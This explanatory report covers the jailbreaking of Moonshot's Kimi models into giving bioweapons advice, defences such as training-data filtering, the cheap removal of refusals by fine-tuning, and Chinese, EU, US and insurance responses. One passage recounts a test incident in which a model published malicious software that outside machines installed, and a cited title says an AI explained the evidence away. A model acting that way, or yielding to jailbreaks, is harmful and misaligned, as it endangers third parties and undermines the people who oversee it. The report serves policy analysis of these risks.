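Maier's account of the announcement describes no equivalent step for biology, the subject of Mindgard's most serious finding. Moonshot disclosed little about how it trained the model, so it might have filtered biology data without mentioning it. But K3 clearly knew the subject. In Agarwal's audit, it scored 88.9 percent on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological hazards, compared with 85.0 percent for GPT-4o and about 25 percent for guessing. K3.1 Pro is K3 with more training, so it probably kept most of that knowledge.

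To remove a subject from a model properly, a developer has to begin before the first stage of training. Software flags and removes training documents that contain dangerous material, and the model learns from the rest.

Refusal training is cheap to undo in open-weight models. Nexairi reports that in the evaluation by Yong and colleagues, $500 of further training cut K2.5's refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests from 100 percent to 5 percent.

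Someone with a copy of the weights could try to teach a filtered model the missing material, so the defence depends on how well the model resists retraining. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch on data without material related to biological threats, then tried to teach them that material. The models still showed substantial resistance after further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, roughly the length of 2,000 books. Earlier methods, which developers apply after the main training, failed after less than a tenth as much retraining.

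The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities from filtering in these experiments, but the wider evidence is mixed. Leaving out a whole field would make a model less useful to doctors, students and vaccine researchers. A narrow filter keeps more of the useful science but is more likely to miss dangerous documents or leave enough related material for the model to work out what was removed.

The *Deep Ignorance* result also may not carry over to Kimi, because K3 is about 400 times the size of the paper's models, which had 6.9 billion parameters. A larger model trained on more text might fill the gaps in its knowledge by combining facts from harmless sources.

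People can also get around the defence without retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the conversation or the model found it with a search tool. Kimi can search the web, so filtering would help most against people who have no access to the dangerous material and don't know where to look. On its own service, Moonshot would still need to control what the model can retrieve and check what it writes.

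Biology may still be a better candidate for this method than hacking. Much of the danger in biology comes from specialised facts and procedures, which a developer can leave out while keeping general science, whereas hacking draws on programming skills that customers pay for. Moonshot has shown that it can train two versions of a model and publish the difference. It could do the same for biology the next time it trains a model from scratch, but another update to K3 would be too late to keep the knowledge out.

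## What oversight is Moonshot under, in China and abroad?

The binding rules Moonshot must follow in China mostly govern chatbots offered to the Chinese public, and none sets a minimum level of resistance to jailbreaks. Since October 16, 2026, Chinese companies have also had to register with the government before sending certain AI technologies abroad, which appears to include publishing the weights of very large models. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to addressing what Mindgard found, because it requires developers of the most powerful models to test them by attacking them. The British and American bodies that tested K3 can't make Moonshot do anything.

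### Rules for chatbots in China

The main regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. It applies to companies that offer AI-generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. Their services must not produce content that endangers national security, promotes terrorism or breaks other laws. Instructions for making a biological weapon would almost certainly fall under one of these bans, though the measures don't explicitly list weapons advice.

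A company that discovers illegal content must stop it, report the matter to the authorities, and fix the cause, for example by retraining the model. It must also act against customers who use the service to break the law. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment, and its operator must file details of its algorithms with the government. Kimi is a general chatbot open to the public, so Moonshot should have had to do both.

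None of this directly protects users abroad. Mindgard is a British firm, and the measures don't cover a service that only people outside China can use. But if the same jailbreak works on Kimi in China, Moonshot has to deal with it there. The jailbreak seems likely to work on both services where they run the same model, although their filters may differ.

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes China's rules for services hosted in the country as unusually well developed, especially on political censorship and monitoring. A company that already filters political content has much of what it needs to filter content about weapons, but whether it does depends partly on what officials test.

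A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and gives more detail on the security of these services. It builds on a technical document from 2024. The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies have good reason to follow it because it describes what a security assessment should cover. Under the 2024 document, a company needs a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a random sample. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of those.

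These limits concern refusal rates, and none caps the attack success rate. A model like K3.1 Pro, which refused nearly all direct requests in FAR.AI's test but complied when attacked, might therefore pass. The standard may also help explain why Moonshot cited a "high refusal rate" in its reply to Mindgard, since Chinese developers already have to measure that rate.

The 2024 document urges companies to watch for the use of AI to write malware or to make biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test for either use.

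### Cybersecurity law and the duty to report flaws

China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective January 1, 2026. A new article on AI commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It directs the government rather than developers, so it doesn't oblige Moonshot to make Kimi harder to jailbreak. The amendments' higher fines matter more to Moonshot. Companies that neglect the security of their networks can now be fined as much as 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the worst cases. If hackers really could use K2.6 to attack others from Moonshot's computers, the relevant rule would be the general duty to keep a network secure.

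Separate rules from 2021 cover flaws in software and other network products. A Chinese maker must maintain a channel for receiving reports, keep logs of them for at least six months, and tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about a flaw within two days of learning of it.

If these rules apply to Mindgard's email of July 27, Moonshot would have had until July 29 to inform the ministry, and would have to keep the log until late January 2027. But it isn't clear that they cover the whole email. A way to run unauthorised code on a company's computers is an ordinary security flaw, whereas a jailbreak that only produces harmful text may not be, for the reasons DeepSeek gave CERT/CC in 2025. It also matters when Moonshot "learned" of the problem, because it's possible that nobody there read the email before September. If the rules apply, though, that would be a poor defence, because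 Moonshot could hardly claim to have a working channel if nobody checked it.

Under the 2021 rules, researchers also may not publish details of a flaw before the maker has a fix, unless the maker and the authorities have been involved in the decision. They may not give details of an unpublished flaw to foreigners other than the maker. A Chinese security firm in Mindgard's position would therefore have had less freedom to publish its findings, so foreign testers are a more important source of information on Chinese models.

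| Chinese rule | Weapons advice | Resistance to jailbreaks | Release of weights | Users abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures | Yes, through broad bans | Duty to fix illegal output once found | No | No |
| National standard | A general caution in the 2024 document | Tests refusal rates only | No | No |
| Cybersecurity Law | Not specifically | Not specifically | No | Only indirectly, through secure networks |
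| Rules on product flaws | No | Unclear whether a jailbreak counts | No | The duty falls on the Chinese maker |

### Guidance and promises

China's AI Safety Governance Framework addresses Mindgard's concerns more directly than any of these rules do. Its second version, from September 2025, discusses the danger that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and how openly released models can pass on their faults. But the framework is guidance, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty.

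Promises by companies are weaker still. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to set limits beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.AI, was among them, but Moonshot was not. In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies made similar promises at home, including one to red-team their models. A regulator couldn't fine a company for breaking either set of promises.

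### The export controls proposed in October 2026

The newest Chinese measure is the most likely to affect open weights. On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may not export freely (商务部, 2026). Twenty-three concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The others concern biomedicine and solar power.

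The commerce ministry explained the draft revision of China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (Xinhua, 2026). The draft would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and require a licence to export technology that uses AI to help find software flaws. The ministry fears that attackers, including groups that work for no state, could use such tools against power grids, government systems or the defence industry.

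Very large models would also need a licence. The threshold is 2 trillion parameters, according to *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Caixin (财新网). K3 and its successor, which Moonshot AI calls a "3T-class" model, are above it, and K2.6 is well below.

The draft is lenient on open models, though. It does not cover technology that is already public, and a company that openly releases a restricted model would automatically get a licence. The ministry expects such releases to go ahead almost as soon as the company reports them.

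| Model | Parameters | Weights published | Position under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | April 2026 | Below the threshold, and already public |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | July 2026 | Above the threshold, but already public |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 trillion | November 2026 | Above the threshold, and public before comments closed |
| A future model of K3's size | More than 2 trillion | Not yet | Automatic licence for an open release |

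Both models that Mindgard jailbroke would therefore escape the controls. K3 Swarm would too, when offered as a service, because the ministry doesn't count access through an app, a website or an API as exporting the model. A foreigner could use a jailbroken Kimi on Moonshot's computers and, legally, no technology would have left China.

The ban on malicious-code technology could be stricter, because companies can't get a licence to export a banned technology. The ban probably doesn't cover K3.1 Pro, although a broad reading might include it because it can turn software flaws into working attacks. The ministry stresses that most entries on the list have specific technical criteria. It also says it wants companies to share leading Chinese models, and a ban on every model that can write an exploit would cover most of them.

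Moonshot announced its cuts to K3.1 Pro's hacking ability eight days after the draft came out. Training a model takes much longer than that, so the published draft can't have been the original reason for the cuts. But the ministry had consulted leading companies beforehand, so Moonshot may have known what the draft would say.

The draft doesn't clearly cover Mindgard's most serious finding, the advice on biological weapons. The ministry wants to ban exports of certain technology involving disease-causing microbes, but it lists this under biomedicine, and its explanation doesn't connect the ban with what a chatbot might write.

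### Are the export controls in force?

The public could comment on the draft until November 15. No final version appears to have followed by early December, so the bans and licences remain proposals. However, a temporary rule took effect on the day of the announcement. Until the final list comes into force, a company must register before it transfers a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use there or gives a foreign company control of the technology's owner.

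That list doesn't explicitly mention publishing weights, but an open licence allows people abroad to use the model, and at least one company has treated publishing weights as covered. MiniMax, another Chinese AI developer, told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered in order to open-source several models and license them abroad, according to the financial news outlet Yicai (第一财经) in *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). DeepSeek had also registered, according to an account linked to Chinese state television cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026).

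Moonshot should have had to do the same for K3.1 Pro, whose weights TechNode reported on November 5, about three weeks after the rule took effect. Neither report names Moonshot, but this is weak evidence that it failed to register, because a company can register without announcing it.

Registration is mostly record-keeping. The main items on the form are the names of the exporter and the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price. The form suits a sale to one customer better than a free download, which has no known recipient, single destination or price. The announcement doesn't list safety tests among the main items, so officials could have a complete record of K3.1 Pro's release without learning how easily people can jailbreak it. But the form gives officials notice before the weights are released, so they could ask for more information.

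### Could Beijing become stricter?

Webster argues that the Chinese government can stop a company from publishing weights, by legal or other means, and so must have considered the risk from K3 acceptable. That inference is fair if officials looked closely at the model before July 27, but they may not have. Webster thinks the government wants both openness and control and hasn't settled how to balance them. Xi Jinping called for both in a speech in Shanghai in July. Webster thinks threats to China's own networks could eventually lead the government to favor control.

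*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) argues that a compromise is taking shape in which the rules would depend on how sensitive a model is. Under a proposal that Chen Bing of Nankai University made at a Supreme People's Court discussion in May, companies would only have to file paperwork for basic models. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and companies would in principle keep the most sensitive models closed. The October draft adopts the export controls for large models but exempts open releases, so it is much milder than what Chen proposed for frontier models.

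Another Chinese scholar, Huang Li, has proposed prohibiting the release of any model whose weights could help someone work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons. The rule would bear directly on the Mindgard case and would catch the danger before release. But the word "could" makes it difficult to apply, because almost any capable model contains some relevant chemistry and biology. Officials would need a threshold for how much help is too much, and the laboratory trials have shown how hard that help is to measure.

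Beijing also has reasons not to intervene. Cheung and Wang describe open weights as part of a strategy to make up for China's shortage of computing power, help its chip makers and win influence in developing countries. An engineer at Zhipu told them that publishing the largest models changes little for China's security, because few people have the hardware to run them and the United States already has better ones. But Zhipu itself publishes weights, and the argument considers only threats to China. Someone using Kimi to plan an attack could be anywhere.

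Chinese regulators don't seem to have responded publicly to the Mindgard case. *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits*, for instance, mentions no response. Public silence wouldn't be surprising, since officials often deal with companies in private. Cheung and Wang cite a Reuters report that the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

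### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act applies to a developer outside Europe if it makes a general-purpose model available there, even just as a download from a public website. Since August 2025, such a developer has had to have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. It must also give technical documentation to regulators and businesses, and appoint a representative in the EU.

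A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the documentation and representative requirements. K3 probably doesn't qualify, because the European Commission's guidelines rule out licences that require some commercial users to get separate permission, and K3's licence requires this of larger businesses that sell access to models.

The more important question is whether a model poses "systemic risk", because the exemption then disappears and much heavier duties apply. The law presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common estimate multiplies six calculations by the number of parameters a model uses per token and by the number of tokens it learned from. For K2.6, which uses 32 billion parameters at a time, the threshold works out at about 52 trillion tokens:

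10^25 ÷ (6 × 32 billion) ≈ 52 trillion

Moonshot trained the original K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and K2.6 would have needed more than three times as many to cross the threshold. K3 is almost three times as large as K2.6. If the number of parameters it uses per token grew in proportion, it would cross the threshold with around 19 trillion training tokens, an ordinary amount for a leading model. K3 may well be over the threshold, in which case Moonshot has to notify the Commission. The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold.

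The developer of a model with systemic risk must carry out adversarial testing, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The testing requirement is the only binding one considered here that resembles Mindgard's work. The rules don't require a model to be impossible to jailbreak, and a jailbreak by researchers that harms no one probably isn't a serious incident. But a company that tested K3 Swarm properly should have had a good chance of finding the weakness first.

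An EU code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties and lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks they must always assess. Signing is voluntary, and no Chinese developer was on the Commission's list of signatories when the code took effect in August 2025.

The Act gave the Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2, 2026, six days after K3's weights came out. The Commission can demand information, test a model itself, order a developer to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Collecting a fine from Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, could be difficult if it has few assets in Europe. The Commission has more leverage over Kimi's paid service, which Moonshot presumably wants to keep selling to Europeans.

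### What American and British testers can do

UK AISI and CAISI are testing bodies rather than regulators. Both work with developers by agreement, and neither can order Moonshot to hand over its training data, explain how its filters work or fix a jailbreak. But they don't need permission to test Kimi. They assessed K3's hacking ability before the weights were public, and since July 27 they have been able to examine the model on their own computers for as long as they like. Open weights help outside testers because a foreign company with a closed model could block their accounts.

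If they publicly confirmed Mindgard's jailbreak, they would put pressure on Moonshot without needing any legal power. But the weights contain no evidence about the service, such as whether other customers used the jailbreak before Mindgard did.

The United States government has little authority over published weights. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it didn't cover published weights, and the government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang wrote in August 2026 that the government had no legal tool to replace it. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. One obvious chokepoint is the companies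 that rent out the hardware needed to run a model like K3.

### Regulation or prosecution?

Alan Woodward, a professor at the University of Surrey, doubts that international regulation can keep pace with AI. He and Garraghan both want more effort put into identifying and prosecuting people who misuse AI.

Events of the past few months support Woodward's doubt. China opened its draft controls for comment three months after K3 came out, and Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro before the comment period had ended. An international agreement would take longer, since governments would first have to agree on which models are dangerous. But a single government can act quickly when it wants to, as China did with its registration rule, which took effect the day the ministry announced it.

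The most important laws for prosecution already exist. Developing a biological weapon is a serious crime in Britain and the United States, whether or not a chatbot is involved. The police can act before an attack, but finding the person is the harder part.

How hard it is to identify a Kimi user depends on where the model runs. Moonshot has records of its own service, but British police would need its cooperation, or the Chinese government's, to see them. Other companies that host K3 may also have records, some in countries where a court order would be easier to get. Even with those records, police can trace an account to the wrong person. The scientists in Anthropic's report on misuse, for example, had hidden their locations and bought access through resellers.

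When someone runs a downloaded copy of Kimi, there may be no record of the conversations outside their own machine. Police would have to find the suspect another way, such as through a purchase of materials or a tip from someone who knew them, and could use the conversations only as evidence after that.

K3 is too large for most people to run themselves, so they will have to rent access from a hosting company. For now, this gives prosecutors a better chance of tracing people who misuse K3 than one would expect with an open-weight model, provided that hosting companies know who their customers are and keep records. Many will do this reliably only if the law requires it, so Woodward and Garraghan's proposal needs some regulation to work. National rules for hosting companies would be much easier to agree on than an international treaty on AI models, but they would help less as smaller models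 improve and more people can run a capable one on their own hardware.

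## Would insurance cover harm from a jailbroken model?

Insurance would probably cover some harm from a jailbroken model, depending on the kind of harm and the wording of each policy. A company that loses data to hackers has the best chance of a payout. If someone is poisoned with a chatbot's help, the company they sue may not be insured against the claim, especially in the United States, where insurers can now exclude injuries linked to generative AI.

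*Chinese AI models discussed bioweapons after safety controls failed* (Rosanes, 2026), published in the trade magazine Insurance Business on September 30, argued that Moonshot's weeks of silence raised questions that the wording of cyber and technology liability policies did not yet address. The Australian edition's summary adds that brokers can't answer them yet either. Nobody has reported a claim over the Kimi jailbreak, so an invented case is the best way to see where the gaps are.

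### What each policy covers

Businesses usually buy several policies, and each responds to a different kind of event.

| Policy | What usually triggers it | Typical claim |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | A break-in to a computer system or a leak of personal data | Hackers steal customer records |
| Technology errors and omissions (E&O) | A mistake in a technology product or service | Faulty software costs a customer money |
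| General liability | Injury to other people or damage to their property, and some other harms such as defamation | A product injures someone |
| Directors' and officers' | A claim that a company's leaders managed it badly or misled investors | Shareholders sue after a scandal |

The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that insurers designed none of these policies with AI in mind. Many policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, and lawyers call the resulting cover "silent AI". A loss that fits a policy's ordinary trigger may be covered even if AI played a part, but the insurer may dispute the claim. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a market that is split on the question and has no clear standard.

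### An injury caused with a chatbot's help

Suppose an American software company downloads K2.6 and uses it to build a study assistant for chemistry students. A user jailbreaks the assistant, gets advice on making a poison, and injures a neighbour with it. The neighbour could sue the user, the software company or Moonshot.

The user is most clearly to blame but probably can't pay, and insurance rarely covers harm that a policyholder inflicts on purpose. Moonshot has more money, but the neighbour would need a court with authority over a company in Beijing and a way to collect. The neighbour would therefore most likely sue the software company.

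The software company would have trouble passing the cost on to Moonshot. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI's standard terms cap most of its liability to a business customer at what that customer paid over the previous 12 months. Under the same formula, a company that downloaded a model for free would recover nothing.

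To win, the neighbour would have to show that the assistant helped cause the injury. If the user could have found the same advice with a quick search, the company can argue that its product made no difference, so a court might end up assessing uplift, as researchers do. The company can also blame the user's deliberate crime. The rules vary by country. According to CSIS, British law mostly doesn't treat AI as a product, so an injured person has to prove negligence. The EU has extended its product liability rules, which don't require proof of negligence, to software, including AI.

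The software company would normally claim under its general liability policy because someone was physically hurt. The user's intent to cause harm does not necessarily prevent coverage, since the usual exclusion for deliberate injury depends on what the policyholder intended, and the company meant no harm. An exclusion for generative AI, if the policy has one, is the main obstacle.

The other policies fit less well. Technology E&O insurance mainly covers customers' financial losses from faulty products, and many policies exclude bodily injury. It might help if a school that had bought the assistant demanded compensation. Directors' cover would matter only if, for example, investors accused executives of lying about the product's safety.

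A cyber insurer would probably argue that nobody broke in, since the user had permission to message the assistant and stole no data. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., 2026) identifies a similar dispute about prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions for an AI system in, say, a document or web page. It's unclear whether that counts as "unauthorized access" to a computer system. A jailbreak by an ordinary user seems even less likely to count.

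### What would an ignored warning change?

If the software company had been warned about the jailbreak, that would strengthen the neighbour's case and could weaken the company's insurance claim. For example, if a researcher had emailed the company and nobody replied, the neighbour could use the email to show that the company should have foreseen the danger and had time to add a filter.

Similar arguments are already reaching the courts. *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology*, an October 2026 article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, cites British Columbia's allegation that OpenAI failed to alert police to threats made on its platform before a mass shooting. That case concerns a user's threats rather than a researcher's report, but it also depends on what a company should do about a danger it could have known about.

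Cyber, technology E&O and directors' policies usually cover claims made during the policy period, even if the mistake happened earlier. Insurers therefore ask applicants about known problems and often exclude claims that result from them. If the company knew about the jailbreak when it renewed its policy and didn't disclose it, the insurer could have grounds to refuse to pay.

Some insurers also make cover conditional on customers disclosing how they use and govern AI, according to Ropes & Gray. A company that tells its insurer it reviews every safety report could put its cover at risk if it doesn't.

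Coverage is harder to determine if the company was warned in an email that nobody read. A court might hold the company liable because a careful company would have read the email, while its insurance might still apply because the policy excludes only what managers actually knew. Other policies exclude anything the company reasonably should have known, and under those it could lose both the lawsuit and its coverage.

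Businesses that had built products on Kimi had no reason to know about Mindgard's warnings until the firm published in September. After that, it was harder for them to claim they hadn't known.

### What if hackers took over the hosted service?

Suppose hackers jailbreak Kimi on Moonshot's own service and use the company's computers to attack a retailer, as Mindgard feared they could. The retailer would turn first to its own cyber policy, which would normally help pay for the investigation, repairs and lost income. The hackers' use of AI shouldn't prevent this. In *AI exclusions are creeping into insurance*, Davis quotes the insurance broker Alexandra Bretschneider, who has seen some cyber insurers add wording to confirm that they still cover attacks by people using AI.

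The retailer, or its insurer after paying the claim, could then try to recover the money from Moonshot. Many cyber policies include network security liability, which covers a company when its security failure harms others. In 2025 Erin Kenneally asked whether that coverage would protect a provider whose AI agents broke into someone else's system.

*AI Risk Monitoring Failed. Claude Explained The Evidence Away* (Hinton, 2026) connects this question to a real incident. A configuration error connected Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to the internet during a test, and the model published malicious software that 15 outside machines installed. Anthropic believes security firms were running all 15 as sandboxes. A hijacked Kimi would fit existing insurance policies better than this incident does, because a human criminal would have taken control of the service.

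Even so, Ropes & Gray warn that a policy may cover the break-in but not everything the intruder does next. It might not cover claims from the retailer or the bill for computing. Hinton (2026) reports in *Criminals Run AI On Stolen Keys. Some Insurers Now Cap The Bill* that criminals already run AI on stolen accounts and leave the owners to pay, and that some insurers, including QBE, now cap what they will reimburse.

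General liability insurance would be little help to Moonshot, even without an AI exclusion, because standard American policies don't count electronic data as tangible property. News reports don't mention what insurance Moonshot has. According to CSIS, the Chinese state insurer PICC has piloted a policy for generative AI, but it covers copyright, the use of people's images and damage to reputations, not injuries or hacking.

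### The new exclusions for generative AI

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard forms that most American general liability insurers base their policies on. Since January 2026 it has offered three optional exclusions for generative AI. The table shows how they apply to the poisoned neighbour's claim against the software company.

| Form | What it excludes | Effect on the neighbour's claim |
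|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation | No cover |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | None |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate cover for products and completed work | No cover under that part |

The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 35 08, covers claims "arising out of" generative AI, so a claim needs only a connection with the technology to be excluded. The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content such as text, images or code, and Kimi clearly fits that definition. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes (2026) warns that a building contractor who used AI for a single estimate could lose cover for a later claim on that job. The neighbour's claim would be much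 easier to exclude, because the assistant's advice is the whole basis for suing the company.

Adoption is hard to measure. The best count, from the contractor insurance seller Trades Coverage, found 4,078 state filing records for these exclusions by July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were already in force. Every state except Minnesota had at least one. But these are filings rather than policies, and a national insurer may file in dozens of states. According to CSIS, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026.

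An insurer can also file an exclusion and never use it. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, didn't know in July how many insurers were adopting them. The lawyer Alana McMullin told Jergler that she expects rapid adoption, but that some insurers may hold back because customers could go elsewhere, or may charge more for AI risks instead of excluding them. The founder of Testudo, which sells specialist AI cover, had earlier predicted that 95 percent of insurers would use the forms immediately, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Lam's and McMullin's comments make that prediction look too confident.

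Some insurers have written their own, broader exclusions. W.R. Berkley's exclusion for directors', E&O and fiduciary policies applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI by "any person or entity", according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. Read literally, "any person or entity" includes criminals. If shareholders sued the hacked retailer's directors for neglecting security, the insurer could argue that the hackers' use of Kimi excluded the claim, even if the retailer had never used AI itself. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

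### War, terrorism and disease

Some harm would be hard to insure even without these AI exclusions. General liability policies have long excluded war, and PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) describes an updated ISO exclusion proposed for January 2026. A war exclusion could apply to a cyberattack by a government, though not to a poisoning by a neighbour. After such an attack, the retailer and its insurer might argue about who the hackers worked for.

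American insurers must offer many businesses cover for attacks that the government certifies as terrorism, but the businesses can decline it. Some policies exclude attacks with biological or chemical weapons. Others exclude pollution, and an insurer might argue that this includes a released poison. Exclusions for infectious disease also became more common after the Covid-19 pandemic.

An outbreak is therefore the outcome that makes Mindgard's findings most alarming, and also one of the least likely to be insured. Even if the software company bought a policy with no AI exclusion, that policy might not cover harm from a disease.

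### Are insurers retreating from AI?

CSIS argues that insurers are excluding AI-related damage from their policies, and that this will slow the adoption of AI. It cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests for such exclusions. It also argues that many businesses treat an activity they can't insure as if it were prohibited.

Insurers have good reason to be cautious. They can't easily see which models a customer uses or how well the customer controls them, so they may attract the riskiest customers without knowing it. They also have little experience of what a typical AI claim costs. CSIS gives examples ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for a false answer by an airline's chatbot, to $1.5 billion, for a copyright settlement by Anthropic.

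A business needs only one suitable policy for each risk, so the paper's table of 14 AI risks and eight kinds of insurance is less alarming than it looks. About 80 percent of the boxes are marked "Excluded", but many of them would be in any market, because nobody expects an employment policy to cover a patent dispute. The same table lists injuries caused by AI defects as insurable under general liability. A lack of insurance also doesn't always stop a company from operating. OpenAI is still in business, although it reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, far less than the claims against it.

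Specialist insurers are meanwhile starting to fill the gap in coverage. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June 2026, and Munich Re insures the performance of AI systems it has evaluated. Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million. Either amount would be enough for many cases in which one person is injured, but not for a large outbreak.

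Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concluded that insurers are sorting AI risks by type. This describes insurers' response better than either retreat or growth. Some mainly cover declines in a model's performance, while others concentrate on false answers or deepfake fraud. The comparison relies largely on public descriptions, including marketing, so it can't be used to predict which claims insurers would pay.

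These products could still leave the software company in the example without cover. Testudo's policy covers injuries caused by AI-generated answers, but at launch it was not for developers that customise a model to make their own product. Testudo reasoned that technology E&O already covers companies that sell AI. But technology E&O is little help with a bodily injury claim, and Ropes & Gray report that insurers are adding AI exclusions to it too. An AI policy from AXA XL covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use a service like ChatGPT. A company that runs its own copy of Kimi might qualify, but the policy covers risks such as corrupted training data and breaches of the EU's AI Act, not poisonings.

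### Who is responsible when several companies are involved?

NTI asks who should pay when AI contributes to biological harm. One company may supply the model, another may supply the biological material, and a third may run the experiment. Each knows something the others don't. The AI developer knows what its model can do, the researcher knows the purpose of the work, and the laboratory controls what happens there.

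NTI also asks which of them was in the best position to prevent the harm. That could well be Moonshot if the jailbroken model was on its service, or the company running the model if it was a downloaded copy. A supplier that receives a suspicious order might be better placed than either, since it may be the last business able to stop the user. Insurers could encourage all three to take precautions by charging less to those that do.

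The cost of biological harm is harder to predict than the cost of a fire, because an infection can keep spreading after the laboratory has closed and reach countries where the company has never done business. Some victims may not fall ill, or learn why they did, until much later. NTI asks which country's courts would decide such a case and which policies would pay. A policy that covers only lawsuits in the United States, or only claims made in a particular year, could exclude many of the victims.

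### What if one model fails for many businesses at once?

Insurance works best when one customer's loss doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. It expects to pay $10 million that year. If the claims are independent, it will almost never have to pay more than $25 million. But if every business relies on the same model and all the claims come from a single failure, there is a 1 percent chance of 1,000 claims, or $1 billion. The average cost is still $10 million, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve.

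Leung and colleagues consider this the clearest new problem that AI poses for insurers. CSIS agrees, suggesting that cyber losses are easier to contain because a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software. But it cites the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when ordinary software failed at many businesses at once, so the difference seems to be one of degree.

Jailbreaks should be less likely to cause many losses at once than a model that malfunctions by itself. If someone published a jailbreak for K2.6, many products built on the model could become vulnerable on the same day, but each loss would still require a person to use the jailbreak and do harm. Products with their own filters might block the jailbreak. The greater danger is that one user causes an outbreak, which could produce thousands of claims from a single conversation.

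Open weights make the shared weakness last longer, because Moonshot can't fix downloaded copies. They also make its extent harder to measure. Insurers collect little information about how customers use AI, according to a Lloyd's Market Association survey cited by CSIS, so an insurer may not know how many of its customers depend on Kimi.

CSIS wants the US government to prepare to cover catastrophic AI losses that private insurers can't afford, as it does for terrorism and nuclear accidents. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. CSIS objects that the United States has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places, while businesses have connected AI to millions of processes. The comparison is even weaker for Kimi, because nobody has a list of everyone who runs a copy. A government could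 require Moonshot to carry insurance before selling its hosted service, but the policy might not cover harm done with weights people have already downloaded.
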